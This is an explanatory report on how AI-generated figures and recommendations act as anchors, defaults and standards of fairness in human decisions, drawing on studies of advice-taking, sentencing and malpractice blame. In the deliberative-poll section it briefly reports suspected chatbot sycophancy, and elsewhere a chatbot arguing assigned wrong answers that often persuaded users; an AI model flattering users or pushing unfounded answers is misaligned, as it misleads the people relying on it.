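# How AI Proposals Come to Be Treated as Fair Defaults in Deliberation

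## What it means for a suggestion to carry normative force

An AI proposal is any figure, option, draft or verdict that an AI system presents to people who still have to decide, such as a risk score shown to a judge or a draft statement given to a committee. The proposal carries normative force when people need to justify departing from it, or when they start to use it as the standard for what is fair. Most of the concepts needed here come from half a century of psychological research on how a number or a ready-made option influences the people who see it.

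In a hypothetical dispute, a builder has billed a homeowner 30,000 dollars for a kitchen. The homeowner thinks the work was shoddy and offers 10,000, so they go to an online dispute service. They upload the contract, photographs and angry messages, and the service's AI system proposes 18,000, which neither party has to accept. But in the next round of argument, the builder explains why a late change to the worktops should raise the sum above 18,000, and the homeowner explains why the leaking sink should bring it below. Both have stopped defending their original figures and now justify departures from 18,000, without anyone having to justify 18,000 itself.

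### What the figure may have done

The AI's suggestion may have changed what the parties choose. Without it, they might have settled halfway, at 20,000, instead of at 18,500. An experimenter could show this using only the signed sums from many such disputes, by randomly giving half the pairs a low AI figure and half a high one, then comparing where they settle.

An AI's suggestion may have shifted the burden of justification. One good test is to keep the facts and the proposed settlement fixed, vary the AI's figure, and see from the arguments who has to justify the settlement. Suppose someone suggests that a builder and a homeowner settle at 21,000. If the builder has to justify going higher when the AI's figure is 18,000, and the homeowner has to justify going lower when it is 24,000, then the AI's figure has shifted the burden. Another test is whether onlookers judge a bad outcome more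 harshly when the decision-maker departed from the AI's figure.

Alternatively, the AI's figure may have changed what people judge fair. A signed agreement can't show this, because people may sign just to end the dispute. Researchers have to ask the parties in private, when their answers have no consequences, what the builder deserved, and compare those answers with the answers of people who never saw the figure. Even then, a recently seen number can influence people's answers without their regarding it as a standard. Better evidence would be a judgment that persists after the experimenter withdraws the figure, or that carries over to a similar dispute with no AI involved.

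A suggestion can change what people choose, what they feel they must justify, and what they judge to be fair, and these effects can easily occur separately. A tired homeowner may sign at the suggested 18,000 without explaining the decision to anyone and still feel cheated. An arbitrator may write three pages justifying a departure from a score they consider worthless. Only the burden of justification and the change in fairness judgments count as normative force. A change in choice may result from either of these, or from something much simpler, such as fatigue.

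### Anchors

Anchoring is simpler than normative force. An anchor is a value that a person sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward itself, whether or not it carries information. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of the participants. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce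 the effect.

The two anchors differed by 55 points and the two medians by 20, so the medians moved by about 36 percent of the difference between two meaningless numbers. People can anchor on a number they produce themselves, too. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few terms and then raised the result far too little.

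No participant thought the wheel had set a standard, or that they needed a reason to depart from its number. So a number can change what people choose without having any normative force, and experiments have found that irrelevant numbers influence judges too. Numbers can also affect bargaining. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, cite earlier findings that manipulated listing prices bias even expert estate agents and that first offers may shape final agreements.

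Unlike the wheel, the AI has processed the contract and the photographs, so its figure of 18,000 may be informative. Collins gives the example of someone pricing a four-bedroom house who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. That price is also an anchor, and a sensible one if the buyer adjusts enough for the extra bedroom. But a settlement close to 18,000 doesn't show whether the AI's figure acted as an arbitrary anchor, like the wheel, or an informative one, like the neighbour's sale price.

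### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect, or that others treat as chosen, if nobody acts to change it. The classic field study, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), followed employees of a large American health care and insurance company that changed the enrolment rule for its 401(k) workplace retirement plan on April 1, 1998. Before that date, employees who wanted to save had to fill in a form or make a phone call, then pick a contribution rate and an investment. Afterwards, the company enrolled every new hire automatically at 3 percent of pay, with all the money in a low-risk money market fund. Anyone could opt out or change the rate or fund at any time, and the available funds stayed the same.

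Participation rose markedly, and a substantial share of the new participants kept both the default 3 percent contribution rate and the default money market fund, which very few earlier hires had chosen together. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, other employees at the company put more than 70 percent of their contributions into stocks and less than 10 percent into the money market. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6 percent of pay, so those who stayed at 3 percent received only half of the available match. Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to keep the defaults to inertia and to reading them as the company's advice.

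The 18,000 figure in the kitchen dispute is not strictly a default, because no money changes hands if the builder and homeowner both walk away. It would be a default if the dispute service made its figure binding unless somebody objected within two weeks. The research on defaults applies directly to that arrangement, but only by analogy to the dispute as it stands.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare opt-out with opt-in arrangements. They found an effect of d = 0.68, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For yes-or-no choices, that is about 27 percentage points, a big effect by the standards of behavioural research. The results varied enormously. Forty-six datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed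 no significant effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect. This variation remains largely unexplained. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that study characteristics, subject area and theoretical mechanisms together reduced the variance by only 6.7 percent.

Journals favour striking results, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Statisticians have several ways of estimating the missing studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues tried one on their own data and got a larger effect, although they advise caution because the studies differ so much. The argument is fiercer over nudges as a whole, meaning all the ways of arranging a choice to steer it without forbidding anything. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 across 447 nudge effects. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) then re-analysed their data in a letter, *No evidence for nudging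 after adjusting for publication bias*, as did Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) in another, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

| What the analysis pools | d before correction | d after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Nudges that alter the structure of a choice, defaults among them (Maier and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the data used |
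| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 or 0.11, depending on the data used |
| All nudges (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08, depending on the method |

Neither letter gives a corrected figure for defaults. The second row comes closest, but it covers the whole "structure" class, which in the scheme from *Nudging to move* includes small taxes on shopping bags as well as pre-selected options. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this class undecided. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their pessimism, but they cite the Jachimowicz meta-analysis as their reference, so the exemption is not separate evidence.

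Other critics object to the averaging itself. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, found that the largest effect of a food "nudge" in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. They see no sense in averaging that effect with the effect of a menu's layout, whether or not the average is corrected for publication bias, and they say defaults plainly can have large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction models assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the models will infer many unpublished nudges that backfired to balance the successful ones, and the estimated average will fall toward zero.

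That seems a strong reason not to read "zero on average" as "no effect", but it doesn't make 0.68 a reliable estimate. Corrections have also cut estimates in research well beyond nudging. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean effect across 269 meta-analyses fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Defaults often change people's choices, sometimes by a great deal, but it is hard to predict how much a given default will change them.

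### Weight on advice

Neither the wheel nor the pension plan reveals how far any one person moved, because nobody recorded what that person would have said beforehand. Research on advice-taking gets around this with a simple procedure. A participant gives a first estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a revised estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has travelled:

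weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an arbitrator reads the kitchen file and thinks the builder should get 24,000, then sees the AI's figure of 18,000 and settles on 22,000. The arbitrator has moved 2,000 out of a possible 6,000, which gives the advice a weight of one third. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it outright. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out. A mean weight of one third may describe a group in which everybody moved a third of the way, or one in which a third of the people copied the advice and the rest ignored it.

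What the weight cannot reveal is why anyone moved. The model in Tu and Goel makes this vivid. They imagine people revising a shared draft in turns, and assume that each person's stated position is a blend of that person's ideal and the current draft:

stated position = (1 − λ) × ideal + λ × current draft

With an ideal of 24,000, a draft of 18,000 and a λ (the strength of the pull) of one third, this model gives a stated position of 22,000, the same as the arbitrator's. But the ideal never changes in this model. People ask for less than they want because altering an existing text can take "effort, justification, and social risk", as when two students edit a professor's draft of the lab rules. So the arbitrator may have changed their opinion about what the builder deserves, or may have kept it and named a lower figure to avoid an argument. To find out which, someone would have to ask the arbitrator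 in private what they think is right.

### Predictions and recommendations

The kind of statement the AI system produces also matters. A prediction estimates what will happen, such as that a court would probably award the builder about 18,000. A recommendation to settle at 18,000 adds a value judgment to that prediction. Someone must have decided that the likely court award is the right basis for a settlement, and that neither the homeowner's savings nor the builder's rudeness should affect the amount.

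Pretrial release shows how a recommendation differs from a prediction. Suppose an algorithm estimates a 20 percent chance that a defendant will miss court. A judge who considers a missed hearing four times as bad as a detention should detain only when the chance exceeds 25 percent, and so releases this defendant. A judge who considers it ten times as bad has a threshold of 10 percent, and so detains. Both judges can accept the estimate, but a system that recommends detention has also chosen a threshold for them.

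Everyday usage blurs the difference between a prediction and a recommendation. Collins discusses an experiment in which participants guessed whether students would pass or fail a class with the help of an AI model's guess, which Collins calls a recommendation. In this report's terms it was a prediction, and researchers could check it and the participants' guesses against the students' actual results. There is no such record of what the builder deserves. A researcher can check whether people became more accurate by moving toward an AI's prediction, but accuracy is not the only test of a move toward its recommendation, because people who make that move are partly adopting a judgment about values.

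There are four competing views on whether and why people move toward an AI proposal. Some hold that people are learning from evidence, and that a figure from a reliable system is a good reason to change one's mind. Others argue that a recommendation discourages disagreement, because anyone who departs from it has to explain why and takes the blame if things go badly. A third, more practical view is that some starting proposal is unavoidable, whether it comes from a machine, the chair or the other side's lawyer, and that a good one helps people reach a better decision. Still others doubt that AI proposals have much influence, since people often discount them or override them altogether.

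## The case that following an AI proposal is learning from evidence

Someone who moves toward a reliable AI system's figure may simply be learning from it. On this view, an arbitrator who lowers an award after seeing the AI's figure of 18,000 is treating it as evidence, as a doctor does with a blood test when revising a diagnosis, rather than being biased by an anchor. The view also explains part of the figure's apparent normative force. If the system's past figures have been more accurate than the arbitrator's own, the arbitrator needs a reason to depart from the latest one, because a reliable estimate is itself a reason. The system's track record then also provides a justification for the 18,000, even if nobody in the dispute mentions it.

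### Is it anchoring bias?

Collins makes this argument against Rastogi and colleagues, who in 2022 blamed "anchoring bias" for poor decisions made with AI help. In their experiment, participants guessed whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told participants that the AI model was 85 percent accurate and picked 15 training examples that matched that figure. They then reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 test cases, lowering its accuracy to 58 percent. Participants followed the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues interpreted as anchoring.

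Collins replies that the participants were using the information they had. The experimenters told them the model was 85 percent accurate, and training bore this out, which gave them a strong prior (a belief held before new evidence comes in). Suppose a participant working alone guesses right 60 percent of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. If the model is 85 percent accurate, it will be right in 79 percent of the cases where the two disagree. If it is 58 percent accurate, it will be right in only 48 percent of them. So anyone who believed the experimenters had good reason to follow the model, even though doing so was in fact slightly worse than relying on their own guesses.

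In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three useful facts about each student that participants could see, such as hours of study. People working alone did better than people with the AI on the cases the AI got wrong, but Collins points out that people with the AI did markedly better on the cases it got right. Whatever made participants less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

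This is a good objection to calling the behavior "bias". But it doesn't show that the participants were weighing evidence, since people who made no effort to think would have followed the model too. Collins concedes a version of this point, that we can't tell from the data which people adjusted from an anchor and which deferred unless they saw a clear reason not to.

### The best weight on advice

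Whether someone has moved too far toward advice depends on how far they ought to have moved, and for a quantity with a true value there is a standard answer. Call the true value T. The person's own estimate is T plus an error that averages zero and has a spread (standard deviation) of s. The AI's estimate is T plus an error that averages zero and has a spread of a. Assume that the two errors are independent, so that knowing one gives no hint of the other. A person who puts weight w on the advice ends up at:

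revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The two weights add up to 1, so T comes through unchanged and only the errors mix. Because the errors are independent, the average squared error of the revised estimate is:

(1 − w)² × s² + w² × a²

A larger w shrinks the first term, which comes from the person's mistakes, and swells the second, which comes from the AI's. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −2(1 − w)s² + 2wa² = 0. Solving for w gives:

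w = s² / (s² + a²)

Take a person whose own estimate is 100 with s = 40, and an AI estimate of 160 with a = 20. The best weight is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.8, so the person should move 48 of the 60 points and finish at 148. Other weights leave larger errors:

| Weight on the advice | Typical error of the revised estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the AI) | 40 |
| 0.39 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 (best) | 17.9 |
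| 1 (copy the AI) | 20 |

Even a person whose typical error is twice the AI's can improve on the AI's estimate a little. But such a person does worse by moving only 39 percent of the way toward that estimate than by copying it.

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose the AI's figures also run too high or too low by 40 on average, and the person doesn't know it. The squared lean then joins a² in the denominator, and the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Errors may also overlap, as when the arbitrator and the AI system both rely on the same inflated invoice. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors in the example, the best weight rises to 1, because the person's own estimate no longer contributes anything. (Many users of one model can share its errors as well, which matters when someone later pools their answers.)

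### How much weight people actually give

People usually give advice too little weight by this standard. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. Their benchmark is 0.5, the formula's value when s and a are equal. A weight of 0.39 would be right if the adviser's typical error were about a quarter larger than one's own, which can't be true of everyone when the advisers are similar participants. Participants moved 48 percent of the way toward the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested high quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 32 percent when it suggested low quality. The true averages may be lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias and researchers usually score a move away from the advice as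 zero.

People don't underweight advice only because they don't know how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. The researchers also calculated the best possible decision on every trial from the information the participant had. Participants relied more on some advisers than on others, as they should have, but they still overweighted their own judgment, even when the experimenters described both the adviser's record and their own. They lost most with the better advisers. This may be because the formula gives a better adviser a much larger weight, and people raise theirs only part of the way.

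The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) is one exception. The fitted weights were 0.65 on a company's AI and 0.55 on a personal AI, both with wide margins of error. The ordinary weight-on-advice ratio for the personal AI was 0.41, so the result depends partly on how the weight is calculated.

One explanation of the general pattern, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people may anchor on their own first estimate rather than on the advice, and so adjust too little toward the advice. They also know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that some discounting of advice is sensible because advisers outside the laboratory may not have good intentions. A homeowner might reasonably discount the 18,000 if builders paid for the dispute service.

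A harder problem for the evidence view is that people need to know a, at least roughly, and they seem bad at working it out from conversation alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. The researchers had chosen hard questions (students in a pretest got 47 percent right with two options to choose from), so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against, but people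 often seek advice because they lack such knowledge.

### Sentences close to the judges' average

Unlike dots and exam results, criminal sentences have no right answer that an experimenter can look up, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average sentence given by a group of judges as a conservative benchmark. The study compared 123 retired judges with three families of language model, GPT, Gemini and Claude, on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study argues that a model which beats the judges on this benchmark is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

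That last step doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a model always gives 5. The judges' average is 6 years. On average, the judges differ from it by 2.4 years, while the model differs by 1. But if the right sentence is 9 years, the judges miss it by an average of 3.4 years and the model by 4. The model is sure to be more accurate than the judges only if the right sentence is close enough to their average, and that is the point in dispute. The test is also easy for anything that gives steady answers, since a model that always gave 6 years would get a perfect score.

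The finding still has some bearing on fairness. It is unfair for a defendant's sentence to depend on which judge hears the case, even if nobody can name the correct sentence, and less variation between sentences would address this. But if most of the judges were too harsh on some kind of offender, their average would be too harsh, and a model close to that average would repeat the injustice more consistently. Two cases are also too few to show whether a model distinguishes between defendants who deserve different treatment.

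Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied that second problem in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where applying the rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. The models were less noisy than the humans but far more formalist, meaning that they stuck to the rule where people made allowances. Someone who moved toward the models' verdicts would gain consistency but lose some of those allowances, and the formula does not show whether that is a good trade.

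### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

When there is no right answer to check against, another way to judge AI influence is to compare it with a process that people already regard as a good way to change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then take the survey again. The change between the two surveys is meant to show how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

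Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design, from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six leading AI models and rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, as a control. The others discussed the policies for ten minutes on average. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the researchers' only instruction to the models for these policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker.

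About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, though some of that will be random variation between two answers to the same question. The main test compared the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the AI conversations too (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the match seems to come from discussing the issue rather than from simply chatting to an AI or thinking about the question alone.

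The strength of the association is less clear. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no association, not how closely the two sets of changes match. Hewitt and colleagues chart the relationship but don't state a correlation coefficient in their text. They note that noise in both sets of data probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

On the political questions, the polls had brought people closer together, reducing the standard deviation of their ratings by 0.13, while the AI conversations increased it by 0.11. The conversations may not have caused the increase, since it did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls, did not shrink after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with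 their users, but they haven't tested this explanation.

A match in direction also doesn't show how the models changed people's minds. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They don't want developers to train models toward a perfect match, but they would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign. The benchmark is also limited because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials and all the participants were American. The chatbots were discussion partners and never proposed a figure or draft for a group to accept or amend, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI proposals.

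### What advice about values is evidence of

The formula needs a true value T, because without one there are no errors and so no s or a. In the kitchen dispute it isn't obvious what T would be. Part of the answer is that disagreements about fairness often include disagreements about fact. Suppose the arbitrator favours 24,000 and the AI 18,000, and that 4,500 of the gap arises because the arbitrator overlooked a payment the homeowner had already made. The evidence view easily accounts for that part. The other 1,500 comes from how much a builder should lose for rudeness and a missed deadline that did no damage, and here the view's defenders need to explain what the AI's figure is evidence of.

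The proposal could be evidence of what other people think. T would then be the figure that most people would call fair, and a survey could check it. People may already treat advice on matters of opinion this way. Bailey and colleagues found that when the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 55 percent for subjective or uncertain estimates and 35 percent for objective ones, perhaps because they think consensus settles subjective questions. But Bailey and colleagues also suggest that people may be trying to avoid conflict, which isn't learning. Their category of subjective or uncertain estimates also includes stock forecasts and ratings of services, which are fairly different from moral judgments.

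It is also doubtful that a model's output is a good sample of public opinion. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute a similar idea held by some judges and scholars, that language models can serve as empirical evidence of what ordinary people take a legal text to mean. Even if a model reported opinion accurately, the weight of that opinion would depend on how people had formed it. If a thousand people had each thought about the kitchen separately and arrived near 18,000, the arbitrator would have a good reason to reconsider, but if they had all picked up the same local custom, their agreement would carry little more weight than the custom itself.

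Precedent is a more definite candidate for T, which would then be what courts have awarded in similar cases. There are good reasons to respect precedent, since following it treats like cases alike and lets people plan. Models' outputs seem to reflect precedent fairly well. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of criminal sentencing, found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those courts had imposed. A correlation ignores constant differences, though, so a model that added two years to every court's sentence would still correlate perfectly. If T is precedent, the 18,000 is only a prediction and not yet a recommendation.

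Judges don't always decide by precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. The judges were in error and should have moved toward the model if T is precedent, but the model was in error if T is what experienced judges do. The same problem arises in *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, where three models agreed with the human decisions in 56 to 68 percent of 150 cases and leaned consistently toward rehabilitation. Someone who trusts the human decisions will give the models less weight because of that lean, while someone who thinks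 those decisions too harsh will see it as a correction.

The most ambitious answer is that the AI's figure is evidence of better reasoning. The system has no money in the dispute, doesn't get tired and may have drawn on arguments that the arbitrator missed, so its figure suggests what the arbitrator would think after longer reflection. The comparison with deliberative polls gives this some support, at least for anyone who accepts that the polls improve opinions. But if the system sets out its arguments, the arbitrator can judge them directly, and the figure adds much less. The figure matters most as evidence when the arbitrator can't follow the arguments or never sees them, as with verdicts given without reasons. The arbitrator then has to trust a record of good moral judgment, and nobody can compile one the way Jones and colleagues compiled theirs, by announcing the correct answer after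 each round. A record on factual questions is only a partial substitute, because a model can be accurate about the law and still weigh sympathy differently from a thoughtful judge.

People may not treat an adviser's apparent rationality as strong evidence of what they ought to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made an incentivised decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. But if the chatbots had mostly advised in one direction, and participants had taken the chatbots' apparent rationality as strong evidence of how much they ought to give, donations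 should have shifted.

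## The case that a recommendation makes disagreement costly

A judge may follow a recommendation that has taught them nothing, because being wrong after ignoring it would be worse than being wrong when no recommendation was given. On this view, the arbitrator can stick to the AI's figure of 18,000 even if it hasn't changed their opinion of the builder's work. People can both learn from a recommendation and fear departing from it, and *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the two effects separately.

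### Three thresholds

In the main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Release is the "risky" action and jail the "safe" one. Jailing someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime has a cost of c_I. Releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime has a cost of c_II. Correct decisions have no cost, and the court system that supplies the recommendations assigns the same costs as the judge.

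If the judge believes that the chance of trouble is p, releasing has an expected cost of p × c_II and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. These are equal when p = c_I / (c_I + c_II), so the judge should release at or below that threshold and jail above it. (The earlier pretrial example counted every detention as a cost. This model counts only needless ones, so the same ratio of costs gives a lower threshold.)

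Now a program recommends one of the two actions, and the model adds two losses that only the judge feels. The judge suffers Δ_II after releasing someone against a recommendation to jail, if that person then causes trouble. The judge suffers Δ_I after jailing someone against a recommendation to release, if that person would have behaved. There is no extra loss for departing from the recommendation and being right, or for following it and being wrong. Adding these losses to the costs of the two mistakes gives a different threshold for each recommendation:

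| What the judge sees | Highest chance of trouble at which the judge releases | With c_I = 1, c_II = 2 and both Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 1/3 |
| Recommendation to release | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 1/2 |
| Recommendation to jail | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 1/4 |

Suppose a judge believes the chance of trouble is 30 percent. With no recommendation, the average loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from releasing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from jailing, so the judge releases. After a recommendation to jail, the loss from a release that goes wrong rises from 2 to 3. The average loss from releasing is then 0.9, so the judge jails, while still believing the chance is 30 percent. If the judge instead believes the chance is 40 percent, a recommendation to release changes the decision from jail to release.

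The judge's 30 percent estimate already reflects anything learned from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an artificial case. Each defendant has two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge sees one at the hearing, the program finds the other in its records, and the defendant causes trouble exactly when the two add up to at least 1. A judge who sees 0.15 puts the chance of trouble at 15 percent, since the program's number would have to be at least 0.85. If the program recommends jail whenever its number is above 0.5, a judge who sees a jail recommendation can rule out the lower half, and the chance of trouble doubles to 30 percent.

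That doubling is learning, which the evidence view explains. But 30 percent is below one third, so a judge who cared only about the two mistakes would release the defendant. The judge jails the defendant because Δ_II has lowered the threshold from one third to one quarter.

A risk score can discourage disagreement even when nobody has written a recommendation. If a judge reads a high score as a recommendation to jail, the extra loss from a release that goes wrong may grow with the score, since the release looks worse after a score of 80 percent than after one of 40 percent.

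### Blame

The extra loss comes partly from other people's reactions. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the pre-employment test favoured the candidate, and that a doctor who harms a patient may face more scrutiny if they departed from an algorithm's advice. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly holds, in discussing medical liability, that following the machine's recommendation looks like the safer option from a purely legal perspective.

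Judges probably get more blame for releasing someone who commits a crime than for jailing someone harmless, because the first mistake is visible, while nobody finds out how the jailed person would have behaved. So Δ_II may be large while Δ_I is close to zero. With Δ_I at zero in the worked example, a recommendation to release leaves the threshold at one third, while a recommendation to jail still lowers it to one quarter. Fear of blame would then only increase the number of people in jail.

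The model shows what follows if these losses exist, but it isn't evidence that they do. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky as evidence from real judges. The most direct evidence about blame comes from experiments with mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer in a hospital that routinely used an AI system to advise on chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

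Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the question to lay jurors. The average ratings were:

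| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both papers emphasise the comparison between doctors who accepted and doctors who rejected the same advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who rejected it got clearly lower ratings. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, the two groups were rated about equally. But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual dose, and people may blame the doctor for that. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more revealing. Among Americans in 2020, doctors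 who agreed with the AI were rated 1.22 points higher, whichever dose they gave. This comparison is close to the test of a shifted burden proposed for the kitchen dispute, which keeps the outcome fixed and changes only the AI's figure.

Among Americans in 2023, the same comparison gives 0.42 points for both doses, about a third of the earlier effect. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the pattern did recur, but the smaller effect matters for any estimate of Δ. Recruitment and wording differed somewhat between the surveys, so attitudes to AI may not have changed as much as the drop implies. In Germany, agreement with the AI made a statistically clear difference for only one of the two doses in each group: the standard dose among the general public (0.30 points) and the nonstandard dose among physicians (about 0.76).

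Studies of radiologists also suggest that disagreeing with an AI can bring more blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if he or she had agreed with the AI.

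How much protection this gives in practice is less certain. Real jurors would reach a verdict rather than rate reasonableness, and they would hear experts argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the system. People can also hold someone less responsible without punishing them less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted slightly more responsibility onto the adviser when someone had followed generous advice from a human than when the advice came from an AI, but they did not punish people less for following the human's advice. The study compared two kinds of adviser, so it doesn't show whether following an AI protects people better than having no advice at all.

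### Loss aversion

The extra loss could also arise when nobody else is watching. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets the reference point. If the recommendation is to jail someone, the judge compares each possible result of releasing that person with the result of jailing them.

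Releasing a defendant who behaves avoids a needless detention, a gain of 1. Releasing one who causes trouble brings a loss of 2, which the judge feels as 2k, where k is a number above 1 that measures loss aversion. The judge releases as long as (1 − p) × 1 is at least p × 2k, so the threshold for p is 1 / (1 + 2k). With k = 1.5, the threshold is one quarter, the same as a Δ_II of 1 produced.

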